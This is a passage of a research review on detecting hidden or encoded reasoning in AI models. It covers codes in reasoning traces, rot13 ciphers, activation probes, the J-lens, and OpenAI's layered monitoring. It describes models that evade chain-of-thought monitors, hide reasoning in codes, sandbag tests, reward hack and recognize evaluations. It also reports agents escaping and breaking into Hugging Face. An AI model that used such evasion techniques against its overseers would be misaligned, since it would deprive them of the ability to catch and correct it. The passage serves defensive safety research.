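Dividing the gap $I_M - I_O$ by $I_M$ gives a normalized gap of $1 - I_O/I_M$. If the trace helps the model, this is the share of the benefit that the outside reader misses. The model and the outside reader both have to answer immediately, so they can't make up for an unhelpful trace by reasoning in writing.

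In an invented example using the switch problem, the model is right 52 percent of the time without its trace and 95 percent with it, a gain of 43 points. The outside reader goes from 51 to 55 percent, a gain of 4. The gap is 39 points, and the normalized gap is 0.91. If the trace had spelled out the positions in words, the outside reader would also have reached about 95 percent, and the gap would have been close to zero.

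Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on coin-tracking models that had learned different numbers of code words. The two-word model used "Sun" and "Moon", and the four-word model also used "East" and "West".

| Model that wrote the trace | Outside reader | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 0.92 |
| Two code words | No code words | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |
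| Any of the three | The same model | About 0 |

The outside reader is missing two code words in both the second and third rows, yet the gaps are very different. A reader who already knows "Sun" and "Moon" may be able to work out the other two from context. The size of the gap therefore depends on what the reader can do with the text, and the number of unknown words doesn't predict it well.

The measure also detected all six codes in the loan summaries, including the two that were carried by the meaning of the text and that paraphrasing had hardly affected. The outside reader, which had been trained on ordinary summaries, scored 27 to 52 points lower than the model that could read the code.

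One of the largest gaps, 52 points, was partly due to unfamiliar style rather than the code. For the code in upper-case and lower-case headings, the outside reader's accuracy was 48 percent, compared with 68 percent on ordinary summaries. The coded summaries were longer and more hedged than the ones the reader had trained on, and it tended to accept every loan. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65 percent, so unfamiliar style accounted for about 17 points of the gap.

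### Choosing the reader and the question

A weak outside reader can make plain reasoning look like a code, because it may fail to follow an argument that the model follows easily. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing readers of different abilities. If even very capable readers miss what the model gets from the trace, a code is more likely. A weak reader may also gain more from a plain trace than the model does, because it had more to learn, and the measured gap (the model's gain minus the reader's) is then negative.

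The reader also mustn't be able to decode the trace. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a substitution cipher, readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than readers based on GPT-5, possibly because related models share patterns that help them decode each other's text. A related model may therefore be good at decoding a trace but poor at detecting that it contains a code. An earlier version of the same model could be especially poor at detection if it had already learned part of the code.

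The gap also depends on the question. In another test, Anwar and colleagues applied rot13 to the words of a trace and left the numbers alone. The outside reader could still get the answer to a mathematics problem from the numbers, so the gap was near zero. When the task was to spot remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested, the gap rose sharply as they ciphered more words. A developer worried about sabotage has to ask a question that a hidden sabotage plan would help answer. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of such questions based on specific threats.

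The method also requires the investigator to replay the trace to both readers, let them act somewhere safe, and see the effect during the test, so it would miss a hidden instruction that the model acts on a month later. But it can detect very short messages, since one hidden bit can change a decision completely.

Omitted reasoning and internalized computation usually produce no gap, because the trace contains nothing that either reader can use. A gap could still arise if the model had learned to compute over the trace's token positions and the outside reader had not. The trace would then help only the model, even if its words meant nothing. Replacing the trace with filler of the same length would reveal this.

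### Why a code leaves evidence in the activations

A model has to decode its code to use it. If two traces of the switch problem differ only in the last full stop, the model can continue them differently only if they produce different activations when it works on the next line. An investigator with access to the network can look for this difference in activations without first finding the feature of the text that causes it.

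One approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The investigator could train it on plain traces, which state the switch's position, and then apply it to the suspected trace. If changing a full stop flips the probe's reading, the model is probably getting the position from the punctuation.

But the difference in activations may take an unfamiliar form. A model could learn that after a "flip" it should end the line the opposite way from the last one. It would then track the switch perfectly without representing "on" and "off" as it does in plain English, so a probe trained on plain traces might find nothing.

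### Recovering reasoning written in rot13

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tried to recover ciphered reasoning from activations without using knowledge of the cipher. They collected responses that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight reasoning model, gave to ordinary user requests. They converted the reasoning in these responses to rot13 and fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of them. The model learned to reason in rot13 and answer in English.

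They then asked it 50 multi-step questions, such as what the capital is of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model got 72 percent right. Its ciphered reasoning usually included the intermediate facts, with the correct person appearing in 73.5 percent of cases and the correct state in 83.7 percent.

To read the activations, Fang and Marks used a technique called the logit lens, which takes the model's conversion of the last layer's vector into token probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. Leaving out a scaling step, if $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $W$ is the matrix that the model uses for its output, the lens computes

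$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell).$$

The most probable token in $p_\ell$ gives a rough idea of which word the network has in its activations at that layer.

For each ciphered word, Fang and Marks measured how much probability the lens gave to its English translation. The probability was low at layer 40 and generally highest in the middle-to-late layers, with a peak around layer 58 of 80. So the model seems to compute the English word first and convert it to rot13 near the end of the forward pass. Fang and Marks compare this with multilingual models, whose middle layers often represent text from many languages in a form close to the model's dominant language.

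They turned this into an automatic decoder:

1. The lens reads the most likely word at each position, and the software drops repeated words.
2. A small Llama model, told only that the text is corrupted, rewrites it as a readable paragraph.
3. A larger Llama model compares the paragraph with the real reasoning and scores the similarity from 0 to 10.

For a question about where the US president in 1905 was born, the text from layer 40 was mostly fragments. The best version, from layer 58, included "need find out where Roosevelt was born many was born New York City". This version kept only words for which the lens gave a strong signal, and that filter improved the scores considerably. Averaging several neighbouring layers hardly helped.

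All 50 questions have nearly the same form, so even traces for different questions resemble each other. Fang and Marks also had the grader score pairs of traces from randomly chosen questions to measure how much similarity comes from the shared form alone.

They also looked for particular ideas by comparing the model's activations for a name in plain English, such as "Sally Ride", with its activations as it wrote in rot13. The similarity rose where the ciphered text mentioned that name, most clearly around layer 20. An investigator could use this method to search a coded trace, but only for topics they had thought of.

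Anyone can translate rot13 without looking inside a network, so the experiment matters mainly as a test of the method. The test was easy in some ways, because the model learned the cipher from translations of its own English reasoning, and the light fine-tuning may have left most of its English-language processing intact. Fang and Marks warn that a code produced by reinforcement learning could be more complex and correspond less neatly to English words. The full stops in the switch problem could also be hard to decode with the logit lens, which is used to find the word the model is about to write, because at the end of a line that might be another full stop.

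The method also doesn't show whether the model uses the ciphered text after writing it, because the lens would find the English word behind each ciphered one either way.

### Testing whether a model already has the skill

All these methods start from a trace that might contain a code. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, a December 2026 post by Shiromani and three co-authors, addresses the earlier question of whether a model can reason steganographically at all. Transfer learning is the effect that training on one task has on how well or how quickly a model learns another.

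This kind of test is based on the idea that a model with a skill should learn a new version of it faster than a model without it. When Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to hide a running total in innocent-looking text, it took 10,200 training steps to learn. A copy that had secretly learned to do this with another code might need only a few hundred.

Fast learning can have other causes, however. Inkling-Small learned the same task in 3,000 steps, less than a third of what the Qwen model needed, and nobody suggests that it had secretly practised the task. Someone comparing different models could easily mistake such a difference for a hidden skill. Comparing a model with a version of itself from before the training that might have taught it the skill would avoid much of this problem. But the later version might still learn faster just because it had become better at following unusual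 instructions or at solving the hidden problem.

### What it means to find nothing

A clean result is more reassuring when the test was likely to find a code if there was one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model uses a code on some task. If a test that would catch 90 percent of such codes finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If the test would catch only 20 percent of them, the chance falls to about 8 percent, so the investigator has learned very little.

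A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how often a model uses a code. If a perfect detector finds no code in 3,000 randomly chosen traces, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one trace in 1,000 contains one. If the detector catches only a quarter of coded traces, the limit rises to four in 1,000.

Developers can estimate a detector's catch rate by planting codes and counting how many it finds, but planted codes may differ from those that emerge in training. Anwar and colleagues' codes each used one known feature, while an emergent code might combine several. A high catch rate on planted codes would also be weak evidence about a model trained against the same detector, because penalizing detected codes selects for codes that the detector misses.

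Researchers also test whether a model *can* evade a monitor when it tries. Emmons and colleagues gave models help that ranged from an explanation of the monitor to reinforcement learning against it. Schulz notes that with enough reinforcement learning, the models evaded the monitor completely.

Schulz argues that developers who want to rely on a monitor after release should test the model with every kind of help a prompt can provide. A widely used model will eventually read descriptions of codes, including the research papers about them. It's harder to decide how much reinforcement learning to include in the test. The amount should be comparable to any pressure towards hidden reasoning in the model's own training, but nobody has a rigorous way to compare the two.

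A model could also fail these tests on purpose. It might pretend that it can't use a code, or avoid trying one during reinforcement learning so that training never reinforces it. When Schulz wrote in 2025, researchers had proposed ways to prevent this but hadn't shown that they worked. Anwar and colleagues think their measure would be harder to cheat than most. A model that ignored its own trace would look suspicious, so to cheat it would have to do only as well as the outside reader. The investigator can make that harder by keeping the reader's identity secret or using several readers.

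Even a good test covers only the model and tasks it was run on. Developers would have to repeat it for each new model, especially if monitorability declines with scale, as Pachocki and colleagues expect.

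## Reading reasoning that was never written

A model that solves the switch problem in its activations leaves no line endings or code words to decode. An investigator has to find something in the activations that tracks an intermediate conclusion or an intention, and then show that the model's action depends on it. The second step is needed because a network represents many things it doesn't act on. For example, a model that reads a news story about fraud will have something like "fraud" in its activations, whatever it does next.

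Investigators may also not know what to look for. Suppose the network combines the 24 instructions in pairs. After one round it has twelve results, and it may never compute where the switch was after line 7. An investigator who searched for that position would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model had guessed.

### Probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector $h$ and turns it into a probability,

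$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples, so the investigator must know which property to detect and already have cases with and without it. Once trained, the probe adds very little computation, since the model computes $h$ anyway.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an even simpler method. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, took simple synthetic code examples and subtracted the average activations for one group from the average for another to get a direction in activation space that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction meant, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. They found a passage about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information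 it would need later.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that CoT monitors miss, and that they also work well outside their training data. It also found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts by three open-weight models on three benchmarks. The examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory, which are much milder than breaking into a company's servers. A probe that responds to all of these may be poor at picking out the dangerous ones.

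Probes can also detect a behaviour from evidence in the text. If a prompt tells a model to underperform, or the trace mentions doing so, the activations at those words will contain the idea, and a text monitor could have found it more directly. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests how much this affects probe performance, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random example of the behaviour than to a random example without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

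Removing the telltale text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for biased answers and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The sandbagging probe was therefore barely better than chance when a developer couldn't rely on the text.

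### Activations behind an obfuscated trace

The 2026 workshop paper *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports a more encouraging result. It reproduces on open models an effect OpenAI had found in its own. When the reward depended on both the task and a CoT monitor, models learned to write harmless-looking traces and kept cheating.

The paper uses two honeypots, which are environments that tempt a model to cheat. One consists of basic programming problems that the model can also solve honestly, so it can respond to the monitor by becoming honest. In the other, called Largest Island, the model can earn the reward only by cheating. The pressure to hide the cheating is stronger there, because an honest model gets no task reward.

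Linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens kept a high recall after the models had learned to fool the monitor. Recall is the share of actual cheats that a detector flags. High recall is useful only with a low rate of false alarms, because a probe that flagged every attempt would have perfect recall. Cheating also made the activations at the reasoning tokens diverge from those at the answer tokens. A monitor might be able to use this divergence to detect a kind of cheat it has no examples of.

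The reward depended on what the text monitor flagged, so training did not directly reward hiding anything from the probes. The result supports using a probe as a second check on a model whose reasoning traces have been trained against a text monitor. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the probe were part of the reward.

### Monitoring models that reason in vectors

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared monitors on models that write their reasoning and models that instead feed vectors back into the network. They used four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in vectors, using methods called CODI and SIM-CoT. Both methods train the network to imitate its own written reasoning internally, and SIM-CoT also trains a decoder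 to recover each written step from the matching vector.

The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is 1020. If $\hat{y}_1$ is the model's answer with the hint and $\hat{y}_0$ its answer without, they counted it as relying on the hint when

$$\hat{y}_1 \neq \hat{y}_0 \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}_1 = y_{\text{hint}}.$$

The monitor had access only to the run with the hint. Some of the original models hardly used hints, so the researchers fine-tuned all four to use them.

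The table shows the AUROC of a probe on the activations at the answer tokens. Each "new" column uses a dataset the probe was not trained on. The scores on the familiar datasets are calculated by adding the reported drop to the scores on the new ones.

| Model | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Everyday questions, familiar | Everyday questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
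| Written reasoning | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Vectors (CODI) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On math problems, the probe worked about as well without readable reasoning. On everyday questions, the probes for the two vector models got much worse when the dataset changed, and one fell almost to chance.

Written reasoning helped a text monitor only where it contradicted the model's answer. In mathematics, the answer contradicted the last computed step 79 percent of the time when the model relied on the hint, and 4 percent of the time when it did not. On everyday questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hinted answer. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the traces for hint-reliant answers to everyday questions with traces from random other questions to force a mismatch. The text monitor's AUROC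 rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the network's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. That seems right for their set-up, but the hint always gave the correct answer, so a model could count as relying on it only if it would have got the question wrong by itself. By the end of fine-tuning, the models gave the hinted answer more than 90 percent of the time, so the label for relying on the hint had nearly become a label for questions the model couldn't solve alone. A probe could do well by detecting that the model found the question hard, and might then fail on a model that works out the right answer but drops it to please the user.

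The experiment used correct hints because a wrong hint would rarely match the model's unaided answer, so a monitor could detect reliance on it just by checking whether the model's answer matched.

The probe also relied mostly on the answer token, so it worked at the moment the model answered, which may be too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. When the researchers restricted the probe to the reasoning, it could still partly detect reliance on the hint. In mathematics, it did better than a text monitor for the vector models, while the text monitor mostly did better for written reasoning. Scores were generally lower on everyday questions. Earlier work had found that deleting the vectors on such questions doesn't hurt accuracy, so the vectors may have contained little reasoning to detect.

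### Translating activations into words

Projecting activations onto the vocabulary requires no labelled examples and might turn up any word the model can produce. Fang and Marks used one such method, the logit lens, to recover reasoning written in rot13. Ferreira and colleagues applied it to the vectors of CODI and SIM-CoT. On mathematics problems, the lens often produced numbers from the calculation, and a monitor fine-tuned on its output performed as well as one that had the written reasoning. On everyday questions, it produced mostly unreadable fragments. SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder did no better on those questions and produced the same phrase about "People" for every vector.

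The logit lens treats a vector from a middle layer as if it were already in the format of the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the change in format. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. The estimate is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

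$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $t'$ is position $t$ or a later one, and $W$ turns vectors into scores for each token, as in the logit lens. The result ranks the words that such a vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the J-lens becomes the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but the J-lens recovers readable content from earlier ones.

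When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers. An investigator could have seen this without knowing the method in advance.

The J-lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss an idea that takes a phrase to express or has no name. It also produces a list of words without showing how they relate. If "secretly" appears, the model may be planning something in secret, or it may be processing text about someone who is.

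### Changing an intermediate conclusion

To find out whether a model uses a concept, an investigator can replace it in the activations and see what happens. Gurnee and colleagues use the J-lens for this. If $v_s$ is the direction for the original word and $v_t$ the direction for its replacement, they form the matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$, find how strongly the activation expresses each word, and exchange the two amounts:

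$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

The symbol $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which calculates the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The rest of the activation stays the same.

One prompt was a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens but in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's top answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

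Replacing the animal took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than replacing the number, which fits a model that identifies the animal first and then recalls how many legs it has. If the swap had worked because the direction for "ant" already contained some "6", both replacements should have taken effect at the same depth.

In a further experiment, the researchers built a probe for each unspoken intermediate without using the J-lens, then split the probe's direction into a part that J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the relevant J-lens directions fixed. So a probe can respond accurately to a concept in the activations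 while mostly reading a part that has little effect on the model's reasoning.

Interventions need the most prior knowledge of any of these methods. The investigator has to choose a concept and a replacement, and predict how the action should change. This is easy when the concept is "spider" and the replacement is "ant", but much harder when the concept is an intention to sabotage a program, because nobody can say exactly what should replace it or which lines of code should change.

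A failed swap is also hard to interpret. Even when the intermediates were known, three swaps in ten failed on the larger models. Another set of experiments swapped countries, months, animals and numbers, and failures were concentrated where the lens had found the original concept only weakly. Swaps of number words often failed. The model may have done the arithmetic differently, or its internal representation of small numbers may not match the words for them.

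### Conclusions a model could state and doesn't

The J-lens identifies words a model is poised to output, even if it never writes them, so it can help detect omitted reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" was the lens's top word across a range of layers, though the output didn't mention fruit. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

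They use the term *J-space* for the part of activation space that a small number of these word directions can express at once. Its contents affect only some of the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

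In another experiment, the lens did not show the relevant information at all. The model continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke them in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

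Anthropic summarizes the broader finding in similar terms. With the J-space blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

This suggests that the J-lens should work best for monitoring reasoning that a model has to put together for the occasion, such as a short plan to get around a test. It may miss influences that work automatically. If a patient's sex affects a diagnosis in the way that line width affects a line break, the lens might show nothing. The same could be true of a cheat that training has made routine. Nobody has tested either case, but in his personal introduction to *Loss of oversight*, Jordan Taylor writes that undesired behaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model has no introspective awareness of it, as with some planted backdoors.

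Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models with known problems. It produced "secretly" and "trick" in a model they had trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit biases in the models that scored it. In ordinary Claude models undergoing safety tests, it sometimes produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognized the test. Removing those concepts from the activations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. This helps testers, because good behaviour in a test that the model recognizes is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

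### Models trained to describe activations

Investigators have to interpret a list of words themselves, so some researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which they describe as general-purpose explainers of activations. Ferreira and colleagues place these oracles in a family of trained decoders, alongside methods that insert an activation into a prompt and have an ordinary model describe it.

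*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs no labelled descriptions and doesn't require the investigator to know what to look for. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, reconstructs the activation from that text. Reinforcement learning trains the two together, giving more reward to descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation more accurately.

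A description can earn this reward even if its ordinary meaning is false. In principle, training could produce a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor. A reward for correct answers creates the same problem for a chain of thought. In the published experiments, however, the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative as training went on.

*AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of recent papers, reports how Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions helped trace some unexpected replies in Russian to malformed training data. They also indicated that on 10 of 16 evaluations, the model recognized the test more than 5 percent of the time. On seven of those, it never wrote that it was being tested. The method also gave a rate of 4 percent on ordinary conversations, which contained no test, so a result just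 above 5 percent means little by itself. The rates did move in the expected direction when the researchers made the tests more realistic or directly strengthened the model's awareness of testing, which is more convincing evidence.

In a separate test, AI agents with these descriptions but no access to the training data worked out why a deliberately flawed model behaved badly, while agents without the descriptions failed.

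According to the digest, the verbalizer also invents specific details, and themes that recur across many descriptions are more trustworthy than any single claim. For example, a description that mentions a plan to copy a password on Thursday might be good evidence that the activation relates to passwords, but no evidence about Thursday. The results also depend on the layer chosen. An investigator who wants to act on a description still has to confirm it another way, such as by changing the activation.

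### Activation probes at OpenAI

Probes already help monitor frontier models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed in order by a model-based reviewer, an agent that investigates suspicious cases, and an automated investigation.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes don't flag. It samples this activity because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

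Suppose, for example, that 100 out of a million sessions involve misbehaviour, and the probes flag 95 of them along with 2 percent of the innocent ones. The reviewer then receives about 20,000 flagged sessions and 49,000 from the random sample, which together are only about 7 percent of the total. But the chance that the sample includes any of the five missed sessions is only about 23 percent. Random sampling is therefore much better at revealing common misbehaviour that the probes miss than at catching rare cases.

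The reviewer also works from the agent's conversation, trace and tool use. If the probes miss a plan the model never wrote down, the next layer can detect it only through the model's actions.

OpenAI's most sensitive activity doesn't go through the probes. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer because of the probes' sensitivity. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet during a training run, but the probes played no part in that detection if such runs already skipped them.

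OpenAI also replayed the July attack on Hugging Face with its current monitors. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. The alarm came from the whole system, so it doesn't show what the probes contributed.

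### Training against a probe

If a developer includes the probe's output in the reward, undetected cheating still gets the highest reward, as it does with a text monitor. Training could make the model honest, or it could change the activations so that the probe no longer detects the cheating.

A model has less freedom to leave information out of its activations than out of its text. It can drop a sentence from its trace and still act the same way, but if it acts differently in two situations, its activations have to differ somewhere. So training can't remove all the information while the behaviour continues, but it can change the information into a form that a particular probe doesn't detect. What remains may also explain little, such as a decision to print a certain number with no sign of why.

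Experiments suggest that this concern is justified in some cases but not all. Gupta and Jenner (*RL-Obfuscation*, 2025) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters to produce harmful text without triggering activation monitors, and the models evaded some monitors but not others. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether reasoning in vectors would remain detectable under reinforcement learning.

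A developer could retrain the probe as the model changes, but this requires new labelled examples. Once neither the text monitor nor the old probe detects the model's cheating, the developer has to find those examples some other way. Retraining works best for cheats that leave evidence in the outcome, such as writing a program that passes the tests but fails on everything else.

Developers can use the probe's alarms without including them in the reward. Goodfire suggests using them to pause runs and stop a cheat in progress, and to find and fix the broken environments or impossible tasks that encourage cheating.

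Less direct uses of a probe still create some pressure. If a developer trains eight versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, that choice favours versions whose misbehaviour the probe misses. This pressure is far weaker than that from thousands of reinforcement-learning updates, since choosing one of eight gives at most three bits of selection. To keep one check free of this pressure, a developer could reserve a probe for measurement and never use it to choose between models.

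Training a model on what it says may also affect what the J-lens can find. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those words from the J-space largely undid the improvement. If training on statements can add concepts to the J-space, training a model never to admit to cheating might remove some, though the experiment didn't test that.

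### The ground-truth problem

To measure how well a detector finds unwritten reasoning, researchers need cases in which they know what that reasoning was. They usually create these cases by training the reasoning into a model. Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned their models to follow hints. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* trained models in honeypots to get examples of cheating. The models that concealed their sandbagging from probes, and those in which the J-lens found "secretly" and "reward", also learned their behaviour from researchers.

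Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. A short round of fine-tuning on one behaviour could leave a single strong signal in the activations, while a tendency that developed over a long training run might be spread across many weaker ones. Planted behaviour could also be unusually hard to detect, if researchers trained the model specifically to leave no sign of it. As with planted codes, the detection rate may therefore not carry over to reasoning that nobody planted.

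The transfer results give some idea of how large the gap could be. The score of SIM-CoT's probe fell from 0.78 to 0.53 when the questions came from a different dataset, even though the model, the behaviour and the kind of hint stayed the same. Moving from planted to natural behaviour would change more than the dataset.

Counterfactual tests can supply labels without planting anything in the model. A researcher can run any model with and without a hint and record whether the answer changes. A change shows that the hint influenced the answer, but not what the model represented internally, so these labels are better for testing detectors of influence than detectors of intention. The method is harder to apply to sabotage, because there is often no single sentence to remove from the prompt.

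Experts interviewed for *Loss of oversight* disagree about whether evidence from misalignment honeypots is meaningful. That report calls methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop but says they are not yet mature enough to make up for losses in other kinds of oversight. Simple probes are the most mature of these methods, and some developers have begun to use them in production.

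A developer can partly make up for the missing labels by comparing methods that fail in different ways. Suppose a probe flags a coding session, the J-lens shows "cheating" at the same step, and removing that concept makes the model solve the problem honestly. The probe may have responded to a word in the instructions, and the lens to something the model had just read, but neither would explain the change in behaviour. To check that removing just any concept wouldn't have the same effect, the developer can remove an unrelated one of the same strength. If the model still cheats, the developer has good evidence about that session, even without a label. The method can't show how many similar sessions went unflagged.
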